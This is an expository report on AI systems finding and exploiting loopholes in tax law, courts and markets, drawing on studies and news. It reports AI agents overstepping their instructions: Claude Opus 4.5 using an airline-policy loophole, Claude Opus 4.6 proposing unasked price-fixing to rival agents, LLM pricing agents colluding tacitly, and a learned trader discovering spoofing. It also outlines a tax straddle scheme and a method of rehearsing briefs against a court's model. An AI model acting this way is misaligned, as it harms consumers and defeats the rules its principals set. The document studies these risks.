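Tax law is a tougher test than a simulation because specialists can check a proposed strategy against real statutes and court decisions. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 strategies that American taxpayers had used, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. The list omits the details needed to carry out a strategy, so each one took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct.

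The researchers gave two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal. An expert gave full marks to any strategy that would work, even if it differed from the known one. o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 and Claude on 7. Both models had substantial help, because someone had already picked the relevant passages out of hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law.

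One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of investments in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of an investment fund and other people own the rest. The fund holds a straddle with a $1,000 loss on one side and a $1,000 gain on the other. The fund sells the losing side, which gives the taxpayer $900 of the loss. The other owners then put in enough money to raise their share to 90%. When the fund sells the winning side later the same year, the taxpayer receives only $100 of the gain.

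The taxpayer can now report a net loss of $800, although the fund as a whole broke even. The other owners have a matching net gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate. Congress restricted straddles, but selling both sides within one tax year avoids those restrictions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier version of the scheme, though o1-preview might have seen a private one in training. In a companion article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), they recall predicting in 2022 that AI would invent strategies from the text of the law alone.

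Models were much worse at recognising strategies that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies to make it fail, then asked newer models whether the result was at least arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36, but o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The models' grades for complete strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's.

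Finding a loophole costs more than the price of a model's answer suggests, because a lawyer still has to check whether the strategy works. If about one strategy in three works, and a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour needs five hours to check each, finding a working strategy costs about $15,000. A large company can easily afford that, but most taxpayers can't. Once models can check strategies reliably, this barrier will largely disappear.

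### What newer models can do

The 2026 results for leading models concern ordinary legal and tax work. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on calculations (87.97%) and on forms and filings (73.18%). Scores for finding the right legal source, which is also needed to find loopholes, ranged from 44.23% for GPT-5.5 to 81.29% for GLM 5.3. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes law professors who graded GPT-5.5 alongside their students and gave it marks from A+ to B+, perhaps no better than o3 a year earlier. However, exam grades can't show much improvement above an A+, and inventing a loophole is a different task from answering an exam question.

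Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as an airline's customer-service agent. The airline's policy barred changes to basic economy flights but let passengers change cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change their flights. The model realised that a customer could upgrade first and then change the flight. Nobody had asked it to look for loopholes, and it lost marks because the correct response in the test was to refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's view that the model seemed to act out of empathy for customers in difficulty.

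In the airline case, the behaviour stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to explain that it was meant to prevent every route to a change. *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman's view that models cannot yet infer what someone means from their literal words. The airline case suggests that a model may follow a policy's purpose when the policy states it. But this model had no stake in defeating the policy, and a model working for a tax adviser might look for a way around the same explanation.

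### Broad standards in place of precise rules

Lawmakers can leave fewer gaps by writing a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", instead of a rule, such as "drive no faster than 60". As the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

A rule costs more to write than a standard, but a standard costs more each time somebody needs advice or a court has to apply it. If a precise rule costs an extra $1 million to draft and saves $200 per use, it pays for itself after 5,000 uses. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for common conduct and standards for rare conduct. A newly invented loophole is rare at first, so it makes sense to back up precise rules with a standard. FERC's broad ban on manipulation played this role in the JPMorgan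 case.

Vague standards make the law less predictable. A small firm that wants to obey the law may not know where the limit lies, and may give up useful business to be safe. Officials also gain discretion that they can use unfairly. Vague standards are a particular problem in criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison.

AI could make standards either more or less practical. If thousands of people each bring a different AI-designed scheme, courts will have to judge every one on its facts, and conduct that used to be rare will become common. But software that reliably predicted how judges apply a standard would give honest firms some of the certainty that a rule provides.

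### Judging substance over form

Courts can also look past the form of a transaction. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, which passed the shares to her. She sold them immediately. Every step fitted the statute's definition of a tax-free reorganisation. The US Supreme Court decided in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) that the reorganisation had no business purpose, so she had to pay the tax.

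Many countries have written similar principles into general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities ignore arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. These principles can defeat a loophole that no drafter foresaw, including one found by an AI system. They also make honest planning less certain, because a company may have to prove that it had a commercial reason for an ordinary reorganisation.

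They work only on schemes that somebody examines. Suppose a scheme saves $1 million, would always fail in court, and has a 5% chance of being audited. If losing means repaying the tax plus a 20% penalty, the taxpayer expects to pay back only $60,000. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many real strategies are likewise likely to lose if tested, but are arguable enough to avoid a penalty.

AI can help make a weak scheme look arguable. While preparing their test, the same researchers showed their legal analyses to three models and revised the analyses to address each valid objection. By the end, o3 and Claude rated all 193 steps as arguable. A tax adviser could use the same procedure to prepare for an audit.

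### Testing laws before they take effect

Governments could run the same search on a draft law and repair it before anyone can exploit it, as Liu and colleagues propose. Their co-author Yulan He told *Science* that regulators could use the method "as an audit" before making regulations, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026). Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the American tax authority but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax.

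A law may still have loopholes even if an AI search finds none. The trained model in SocioHack missed almost two-fifths of the historical loopholes, and the models in the Legal Zero-Days test missed at least 90% of the planted flaws. A search can also produce many false alarms, and Liu and colleagues say that experts must verify every loophole before a government acts on it. Each repair adds text, which makes the law harder to follow and may create new gaps. Publishing the findings would help legislators debate them but would also reveal the loopholes to everyone else.

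### Whether finding or patching gains more

Drafters have some advantages. They can search for loopholes for months before a law takes effect, while an outsider may not see the final text until late. They can change definitions, require licences or make firms disclose new schemes. A government may also be able to afford more computing power than most of the people it regulates.

People looking for loopholes have other advantages. They can work in private, they know their own business better than the regulator does, and they need only one plan that works. They can also adopt new models quickly, while a legislature that knows about a loophole may still need years to agree on a fix. For example, the proposed limits on product hopping had been public for some time but lacked enough votes, and changing Australia's constitution takes a referendum.

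The balance therefore depends on how fast an institution can change its rules to limit the damage from each discovery. An airline can rewrite a ticket policy in an afternoon, and California's grid operator obtained five urgent rule changes while JPMorgan was still bidding. Old statutes are the most vulnerable. According to a Belfer Center article on AI hackers, governments could test new tax laws for loopholes, but there would be a dangerous transition in which AI searches rules written long before such tests existed.

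## Courts: filing, forum choice and the shaping of precedent

Anyone who pays the fee can start a lawsuit in an American court, and the defendant and a judge then usually have to deal with it, however weak it is. The cost of a lawyer and the difficulty of suing without one used to keep many people from filing, whether their claims were strong or weak. Since 2023 far more people have been suing without lawyers, and AI is probably part of the reason.

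### What each step of a lawsuit costs

Before a dispute reaches a court, someone has to realise that they may have a legal claim. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, asked a chatbot what a tenant should do if her landlord wanted her to pay for removing mould from the basement. The chatbot replied that this is typically the landlord's responsibility. A tenant might learn from even this basic answer that she has a case.

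A person who decides to go further faces several choices:

1. **Whether to file.** The complaint has to set out the facts, the legal basis for the claim and the reason this court may hear it.
2. **Which court to use.** The law often allows more than one.
3. **Which motions to file.** A motion asks the judge for a ruling, for example to dismiss the case or to make the other side hand over documents.
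4. **Whether to settle.**
5. **Whether to appeal after losing.**

Each choice takes research and writing, for which American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, according to a survey Arbel cites. At that rate, clients have good reason to skip a motion that probably won't help, sue in the nearest suitable court and drop an appeal with poor odds.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning $20,000 under a federal consumer law, so her claim is worth $1,000 on average. Filing a federal civil case costs $405. If she pays a lawyer $3,000 to draft the papers, she can expect to lose $2,405 by suing. If she drafts them with AI for $20, she can expect to gain $575.

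Her calculation leaves out other people's costs. If the defendant spends $5,000 on a lawyer, that alone is almost nine times her expected gain. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyer, even if it wins, and taxpayers pay for the judge's time.

Cheap drafting also gives a weak claim more force in settlement talks. Suppose a plaintiff has filed a case that would bring in $1,000 on average, and a lawyer would charge another $3,000 to continue it. The plaintiff will probably give up, so the defendant can safely refuse to settle. But if cheap drafting lets the plaintiff continue for $20, the plaintiff has no reason to stop. The defendant now expects to spend $5,000 on lawyers and lose $1,000 on average, and would save money by settling for anything under $6,000. A company that expects many similar claims may still refuse, to avoid attracting more of them.

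The same fall in cost helps people whose claims are good but small. A 60% chance of winning $4,000 is worth $2,400 on average. After costs, a claimant who sues would lose an average of $1,005 with the lawyer but gain $1,975 with AI. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether cheaper drafting will bring courts mostly bad cases or mostly good ones.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

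A *pro se litigant* is a party who goes to court without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners, and matched them to 46 million docket entries. A docket is the court's running list of events in a case, such as motions, replies and orders.

| | Before AI | Latest figure |
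|---|---|---|
| Pro se share of cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Pro se cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per pro se case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Early docket entries from pro se cases rose by 158% per court, because there were more cases and more entries per case. Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was largest in areas such as civil rights, where a clear account of the facts helps a plaintiff a great deal, and close to zero in patent and securities cases, which need expertise throughout.

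To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The 18% covers many complaints by lawyers as well as those by pro se litigants. The share among pro se litigants alone may well be higher, since the archive that supplied the complaints has relatively few of theirs.

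Courts were not yet visibly slower at resolving pro se cases. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from about 60%. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. If AI had mainly brought in hopeless cases, dismissals should have risen more.

Shah and Levy argue that the increase in the pro se share is hard to explain if AI played no part, because the share had been steady for about twenty years. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase, since everybody got access to chatbots at the same time and there is no comparison group without them.

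### Other explanations

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. American households have taken on more debt since 2021, and people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford lawyers. The federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring cases themselves. The paper cites an earlier rise in Shah and Levy's data, from 10% in 2008 to 14% in 2012, when the economy was weak and chatbots didn't exist.

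Debt explains the data poorly. If lawsuits over unpaid bills were the main cause, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen, but it fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, also became less common among pro se litigants. The retreat of federal enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not why the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

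Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because they tend to flag writing by people who use English as a second language, and because the benchmark that Shah and Levy rely on did not include legal documents. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints partly answers the second objection, since complaints are legal documents. Detectors also miss reworded AI text, which would make 18% an underestimate.

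The response's point about who gets the blame is fair. Companies that buy up unpaid debts already file lawsuits in bulk, mostly in state courts, hoping to win by default when the debtor doesn't reply. AI lowers their costs too, but little of that effect would show up in a study of pro se cases in federal courts.

### How AI-drafted complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se* (2026), found a similar rise in federal cases. He scored individual complaints on how uniform their sentences were, how varied their vocabulary was and how often they used words that chatbots favour. Some complaints written before chatbots existed also scored highly, so he subtracted that baseline. About 14% of the newer complaints written without a court's form appeared to involve AI use.

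The high-scoring complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the high-scoring cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others. With only 47 high-scoring cases in the win-rate comparison, that difference could easily be due to chance.

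This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because a lawyer has already turned them down. Some of the gap in dismissals may also arise because the comparison covers only finished cases. High-scoring complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average, and the new cases that have already finished are disproportionately those that judges dismissed quickly.

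Two cases illustrate the burden. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint was dismissed by a federal court in under a month. Three months later he filed a typed complaint and 50 more documents, written with the help of two chatbots. Clerks had to process all of them before the judge dismissed the case again. In Florida, a couple sued their homeowners' association, which they owed a few hundred dollars. According to an opposing lawyer in Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, they sent up to a dozen AI-drafted filings a day. They lost, and the filing fee was about as much as they had owed.

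None of this is skilled manipulation. According to the statistics, more people are getting into court and filing more once they are there, but most of them probably believe what they say. The Florida couple used their tools so badly that they gained nothing. A strategically capable litigant would use cheap legal work differently.

### Choosing a court

Vermont's federal court received about 45 pro se cases a year until 2022. In fiscal 2024 it received 1,121. Nearly all the new ones were from immigrants who had applied for green cards or other benefits and were tired of waiting, some after two years or more. They asked for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a duty, here deciding the application.

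Shah and Levy traced the surge to online groups that had identified Vermont as a good place to sue. The rules allowed applicants to bring these cases there, and Vermont's small court moves quickly. From 2023, members shared instructions for filing there without a lawyer. In one guide, the writer had asked Microsoft's free chatbot for a draft and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, for a total of $555 including the filing fee.

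The petitioners' applications and delays were real, and choosing a fast court required no false statement. But if the immigration agency can decide only so many applications a month, each order that moves a petitioner up the queue makes applicants who don't sue wait longer. If every applicant sued, their places in the queue would be much as before, and each would have spent $555.

People found the opening in Vermont, and AI made it easy for hundreds of others to use. The next step is for software to find such openings itself. Arbel cites work by Frankenreiter and Nyarko on models that predict how a case will end, which can guide the choice of lawyer and court. This describes what such models could do, but their effect on real litigation is harder to establish.

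The value of a prediction depends on the size of the case. Suppose software finds a court where a plaintiff's chance of winning is 8% instead of 5%. That adds $600 to the expected value of a $20,000 claim and $600,000 to that of a $20 million claim. Litigants with large claims will therefore pay for much better predictions than those with small claims, unless the tools become so cheap that everyone has the best ones.

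Courts have some protection against forum shopping because the law restricts where a plaintiff can sue, judges can transfer cases, and many courts assign judges at random. Random assignment doesn't help in a courthouse with only one judge, where choosing the courthouse also means choosing the judge.

### Repeat players and precedent

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a more patient strategy in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished *one-shotters*, such as a person injured in a car accident, from *repeat players*, such as the insurer on the other side. A one-shotter cares about the result of a single case, while a repeat player also cares about the *precedent*, the ruling that courts follow in later cases, and can choose which cases go far enough to produce one.

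Suppose an insurance policy contains an ambiguous clause, and the insurer expects 500 more claims of $10,000 that depend on it. A ruling against the insurer in an appeals court would cost it $5 million on those claims. Two claimants are suing. One is a sympathetic widow with an excellent lawyer, and the insurer thinks it has a 70% chance of losing to her. The other has a bad lawyer and has contradicted himself, so the insurer thinks it has only a 20% chance of losing to him.

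Fighting the widow's claim would cost the insurer $3.5 million on average in future claims. It can offer her $50,000, five times what she is owed, and she would be sensible to accept, which would leave the court with no dispute to decide. The insurer then takes the second case to appeal and has an 80% chance of winning a rule that defeats the other 500 claims. Every statement it makes in court may be true, and the judges may decide the case in front of them correctly, but the law still ends up favouring the insurer because the judges never saw the widow's stronger case.

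This strategy isn't always harmful. Civil rights organisations have also looked for test cases with sympathetic plaintiffs and clear facts, and won rulings that many people now admire.

AI could make case selection more precise. A large insurer has thousands of open disputes, and its lawyers can study only some of them closely. Software could read every file, estimate the chance that each case would set a damaging precedent and recommend which to settle. It could also watch for dangerous cases against other insurers. The growth in pro se litigation may help repeat players too, because it gives them more opponents who argue badly, and so more easy cases to take to appeal.

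An equally good AI adviser would not change the outcome, because it would correctly tell the widow to take the $50,000. She gains nothing from a rule that helps 500 strangers. The insurer's advantage comes from its stake in later cases, and only a party with a similar stake, such as a union, an advocacy group or a public agency, can match it. A class action, in which many claimants sue together, can also do this.

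All this remains a prediction. Settlements are often confidential, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had started choosing its cases this way, with or without AI.

### When both sides have the same tools

If AI helps one side of a dispute, the other side will usually get it too. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that both sides then produce more legal work without either becoming more likely to win, because a client needs better work than the opponent's.

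A standard economic model of contests shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the pages filed. If a page costs $250, each company's best strategy is to file 100 pages, at a cost of $25,000. If AI cuts the price to $25 a page, a company that still filed 100 pages against an opponent's 1,000 would win only 9% of the time. In the new equilibrium, both file 1,000 pages. Each still spends $25,000 and wins half the time, but the judge now has 2,000 pages to read instead of 200.

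The model explains why cheaper legal work need not make lawsuits cheaper, although real judges don't count pages and many courts limit the length of filings. Total cost goes up in this example because of the extra burden on the court, and it can rise further when litigants use paperwork against each other. Curl and colleagues point to *discovery*, the stage when each side must give the other relevant documents. Digital files are much easier to search than paper, but computers didn't make discovery cheap because there were far more files to search, and lawyers learned to demand too many documents or to bury the important ones among thousands of others. A party facing higher costs tends to accept a worse settlement. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

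The federal data fit this account so far. Docket entries per case rose by 38% in cases where a party had no lawyer and by 23% in cases where both sides had one. Cases took as long to finish as before.

The argument is weaker where one side currently has no help. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. A chatbot that gets a defendant to file an answer could change the result, even if the collector has a better chatbot. However, laws against practising law without a licence may discourage companies and charities from offering one to defendants.

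### Remedies and what they cost

Courts have dealt with surges in lawsuits before. Arbel compares the response to a thermostat. When there are too many lawsuits, judges and legislators make suing harder until the number falls. For example, after prisoners began filing many more lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress passed a law to restrict them. But such restrictions also make suing harder for people with good claims.

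**Higher fees.** In the first example, the filing fee would have to rise from $405 to more than $980 to stop a plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning $20,000 and $20 of drafting costs. A fee that high would also stop someone with a 60% chance of recovering $1,600. It would have no effect on people with fee waivers, who file more than a third of recent pro se cases by Cohen-Sasson's count.

**Stricter requirements for complaints.** Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has had to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Arbel points out that this standard screens out weak cases partly because meeting it takes effort, and people seldom put much work into a case they expect to lose. A chatbot can write the detail for them, and may invent some of it. Research he cites found that the stricter standard had little effect on filing except among plaintiffs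 who represent themselves, so raising the standard again could mainly hurt people who write their own complaints honestly.

**Limits on filing.** A judge in Washington state told Law360, in *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, that litigants who once filed one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes". A cap on motions directly addresses this without stopping new plaintiffs from suing. The judge in the Minnesota case went further and ordered staff to shred anything else the man sent. Page limits are less useful because AI can easily shorten a document.

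**Sanctions.** A court that imposed $5,000 penalties would have to punish 11.5% of such plaintiffs to cancel the $575 gain in the example. Penalties make sense for invented citations, which a litigant can check, but are harder to justify for a claim that is merely unlikely to succeed. The threat of penalties may also deter people who can't tell whether a chatbot has described the law correctly.

**Lists of vexatious litigants.** Some states list people who repeatedly file meritless or harassing lawsuits. Law360 reports that California's additions so far in 2026 are more than double those for 2022, and that the number in Texas has nearly tripled. Florida's has risen tenfold, partly because the state widened its definition of a vexatious litigant. Such lists don't affect ordinary litigants, but people are added only after several lawsuits. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints that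 appeared to involve AI came from people with no earlier case in his data.

Arbel doubts that rules banning AI or requiring litigants to disclose it will work. Detection is unreliable, and once most lawyers use AI, disclosing its use will be about as informative to a judge as disclosing the use of a search engine.

Governments could instead pay for more judges. Arbel thinks lawsuits could plausibly double, whereas federal civil filings have so far risen about 14% above their pre-AI average. Even a 14% rise matters when the number of judges is fixed, and Congress last expanded the federal district courts substantially in 1990. Overloading judges can also harm people in unrelated cases. Arbel cites Bert Huang's finding that appeals courts gave civil cases less scrutiny after a surge of administrative cases.

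### AI help for judges

Arbel would prefer that courts use AI themselves, so they can handle more cases without narrowing anyone's rights. Software could sort incoming cases, summarise long filings and check citations. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to a faster procedure, or relaxing the interim guidance that, by their account, stops federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Curl and colleagues are more cautious and want a person to decide each case, which limits how much time software can save. They also worry that judges will adopt AI just to keep up with the parties' use of it. They would let AI decide disputes in private arbitration if both sides freely agreed.

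If a model influenced court decisions, litigants could also target the model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model is more likely to accept a legal position when a better advocate argues for it, and whether the order of the arguments matters. It also separates the effect of legal content from that of style. A court needs a model that responds to good arguments but doesn't favour the litigant who can afford a better writer.

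Skilled advocates sway human judges too, but they can't rehearse in front of the judge who will hear the case. A litigant with a copy of the court's model could test a brief on it thousands of times and keep whichever version won. The tax researchers described earlier did something similar when they revised their legal analyses to address objections that models had generated. A court could make rehearsal harder by keeping its choice of model secret or changing models often. But secrecy would also make it harder for the losing side to learn why it lost and to challenge the decision on appeal.

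## Markets: price manipulation and collusion

Long before AI, banks and funds paid professional traders to outguess one another, and those who did it badly lost money and left. Naive participants therefore can't have protected financial markets from manipulation as much as they protected school admissions. The large-market theorems don't assume naivety either, since they hold even if every trader misreports as profitably as possible.

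The people who set prices at shops, airlines and petrol stations are seldom professional strategists. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* cites research by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), which found that managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with weaker skills overestimated the profit from undercutting rivals, charged less and got into more price wars. These mistakes reduced their employers' profits but saved customers money. Pricing software that avoids the mistakes could end those savings. Firms are adopting such software, and the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010.

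### Moving a price by trading

A person can push up a share price by lying about the company. In 1992 the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed that someone could also profit just by buying and selling, without false statements or inside information, if other investors think the buyer might know something.

Suppose a share trades at $100. Some large purchases come from investors who have discovered that it is worth $120, and others come from bluffers who have no such information. If half the large buyers are informed, investors who notice a large purchase should value the share at $110. A bluffer who buys at an average of $103 and sells at an average of $107, before the share's true value becomes known, makes $4 a share. The investors who bought from the bluffer acted reasonably, because $110 was the right estimate given what they could see.

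This kind of bluffing becomes unprofitable when it is too common. If AI made it so easy that nine in ten large purchases were bluffs, investors would value the share at only $102 after a large purchase, less than the bluffer paid. But an honest investor who had found good news would also have trouble moving the price towards $120, so prices would become less informative.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) defines *spoofing*, which is illegal, as placing large orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand and so change the price. The paper notes that an honest trader with a large order tries not to move the price, because that makes the trade more expensive, whereas a spoofer profits from the movement. Traders treat an exchange's order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, as evidence of supply and demand. *Learning the Spoofability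 of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the opportunity for spoofing to traders reacting to the order book in real time.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) simulated a market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private value, 500 who compared the market price with their own estimate, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Each version of the spoofing strategy ran for 20 simulated days, and an honest version of the same trader ran for 200. Spoofing was profitable and hurt the fast traders. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

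The victims in this simulation were sophisticated traders. False orders can directly mislead only traders who read the order book, so spoofers could have more targets if more investors adopt AI systems that trade on order-book signals.

*TradeGauntlet* (2026), which tests controls on automated traders, reports that Byrd trained a trader that discovered spoofing for itself and a detector that discouraged it. It also cites a model by Wang and Wellman in which manipulators and detectors adapt to each other. These simulations show that a learning system can find manipulation without a human teacher, but not how often it would succeed on a real exchange. That is hard to measure even with real data. *TradeGauntlet* fitted its simulated price response to Nasdaq data but had no independent record of which real orders were manipulative.

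### How a threat of punishment keeps prices high

*Tacit collusion* means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every morning. The table shows their daily profits.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A $1,000, B $1,000 | A $300, B $1,500 |
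| **A charges the low price** | A $1,500, B $300 | A $600, B $600 |

If the two stations set prices only once, each would charge the low price, because that earns more whatever the other charges. But they set prices every day. Suppose each station charges the high price until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. Economists call this a *grim trigger* strategy.

Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Continuing to charge the high price is worth 1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + …, which equals 1,000/(1 − δ). A station that cuts its price earns 1,500 today and 600 on every later day, which is worth 1,500 + 600δ/(1 − δ). Cutting doesn't pay as long as

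δ ≥ (1,500 − 1,000) / (1,500 − 600) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

At ordinary interest rates, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99 cents today, so the stations pass this test easily. Tacit collusion would be everywhere if patience were the only requirement. The stations also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it, and each has to notice when the other cheats. If a discount goes undetected for a year, the cheat collects the extra profit for a year. If demand is unpredictable, a station that loses customers may not know whether its rival cheated or people just drove less.

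Collusion is harder with more sellers. Suppose the cheapest seller takes the whole market and competition drives profits to zero. A seller who cheats then gets everyone's profit for one round, so collusion among *n* equal sellers requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that human limits kept collusion fragile. Managers forget, get angry with rivals and can't process thousands of prices in real time, whereas software can watch every price and punish rivals without emotion. The paper is directly arguing that weak strategic skill protected markets, but its case is theoretical, and the experiments support it only in part.

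### Pricing software that learns to collude

The best-known experiment, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The software keeps a table estimating how much each price is worth in each situation, such as when both sellers charged $1.80 the day before. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. It then adjusts the estimate for the price it used.

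Suppose the table lists the value of charging a certain price as 100. The seller charges that price and earns 12, and the best option in the next situation is valued at 105. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value based on this new evidence is 12 + 0.9 × 105 = 106.5. If the software gives new evidence a weight of 0.1, the estimate in the table rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 106.5 = 100.65.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes two pricing programs that competed in a simulated market, each knowing only its own results and the recent prices. They settled on prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it, and both then returned to the high price. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) stresses that nobody had programmed the punishment or given the sellers a way to communicate.

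Economists doubted that firms would use these programs, because the programs need long, expensive training and a competitor could exploit them. A language model needs no such training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two copies of the model set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but no explanation of how demand worked. The instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, punishment or the fact that the rival was a computer.

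Each unit cost $1, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged $1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The models charged $1.69 on average when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. They charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, when the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit. A merchant could choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect prices.

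In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the higher-priced version with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose by 43% of the maximum possible increase.

The models' written plans help explain why they avoided price cuts. Few plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned them were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced the model's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and reran the next round. Prices rose substantially. The experiment shows that these warnings raise prices, but because they were rare in the original plans, it doesn't show how much of the original increase they caused.

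The researchers also told the models that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price barely changed, at $1.685. This result is consistent with the theory, because even a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers earlier profit, and a seller that patient would still collude.

Language models can restrict competition in other ways. In repeated two-bidder auctions, models whose instructions mentioned that lower winning bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when the instructions emphasised winning. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models selling several products divided the market between themselves.

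Models that can send messages may collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a vending-machine simulation by the company Andon Labs. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents, though nobody had asked it to fix prices, and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Trading programs and two routes to collusion

Traders who know something about a share can also gain by competing less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every share they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 4, the price reaches $108 and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys only 3, the price reaches $106 and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. But a trader who buys 4 while the other buys 3 makes 4 × $5 = $20. The incentives are the same as at the petrol stations, with small orders in place of high prices. The public loses information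 as well as money, because the price ends up further from the share's true value.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied Q-learning programs in a richer version of this market. Two informed programs traded alongside others who bought and sold at random, and a market maker set one price for each round's combined orders. Each experiment was run 1,000 times, and each run continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. The programs learned to collude in one of two ways, depending mainly on the amount of random trading.

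When there was little random trading, the price revealed whether the other program had traded aggressively. The programs learned to place small orders as long as price movements stayed moderate, and to trade aggressively for a while after a large one. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

With a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for punishment to work, but the programs still traded cautiously because they had learned badly, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". If a program places a large order just as random buyers push the price up, it takes a heavy loss, gives large orders a very low score and stops trying them, so the score never recovers. If the random traders had pushed the price down instead, the program would have made a large profit and tried again, and experience would have corrected the inflated score. Only the errors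 caused by bad luck persist, so both programs end up avoiding large orders, and each profits from the other's caution.

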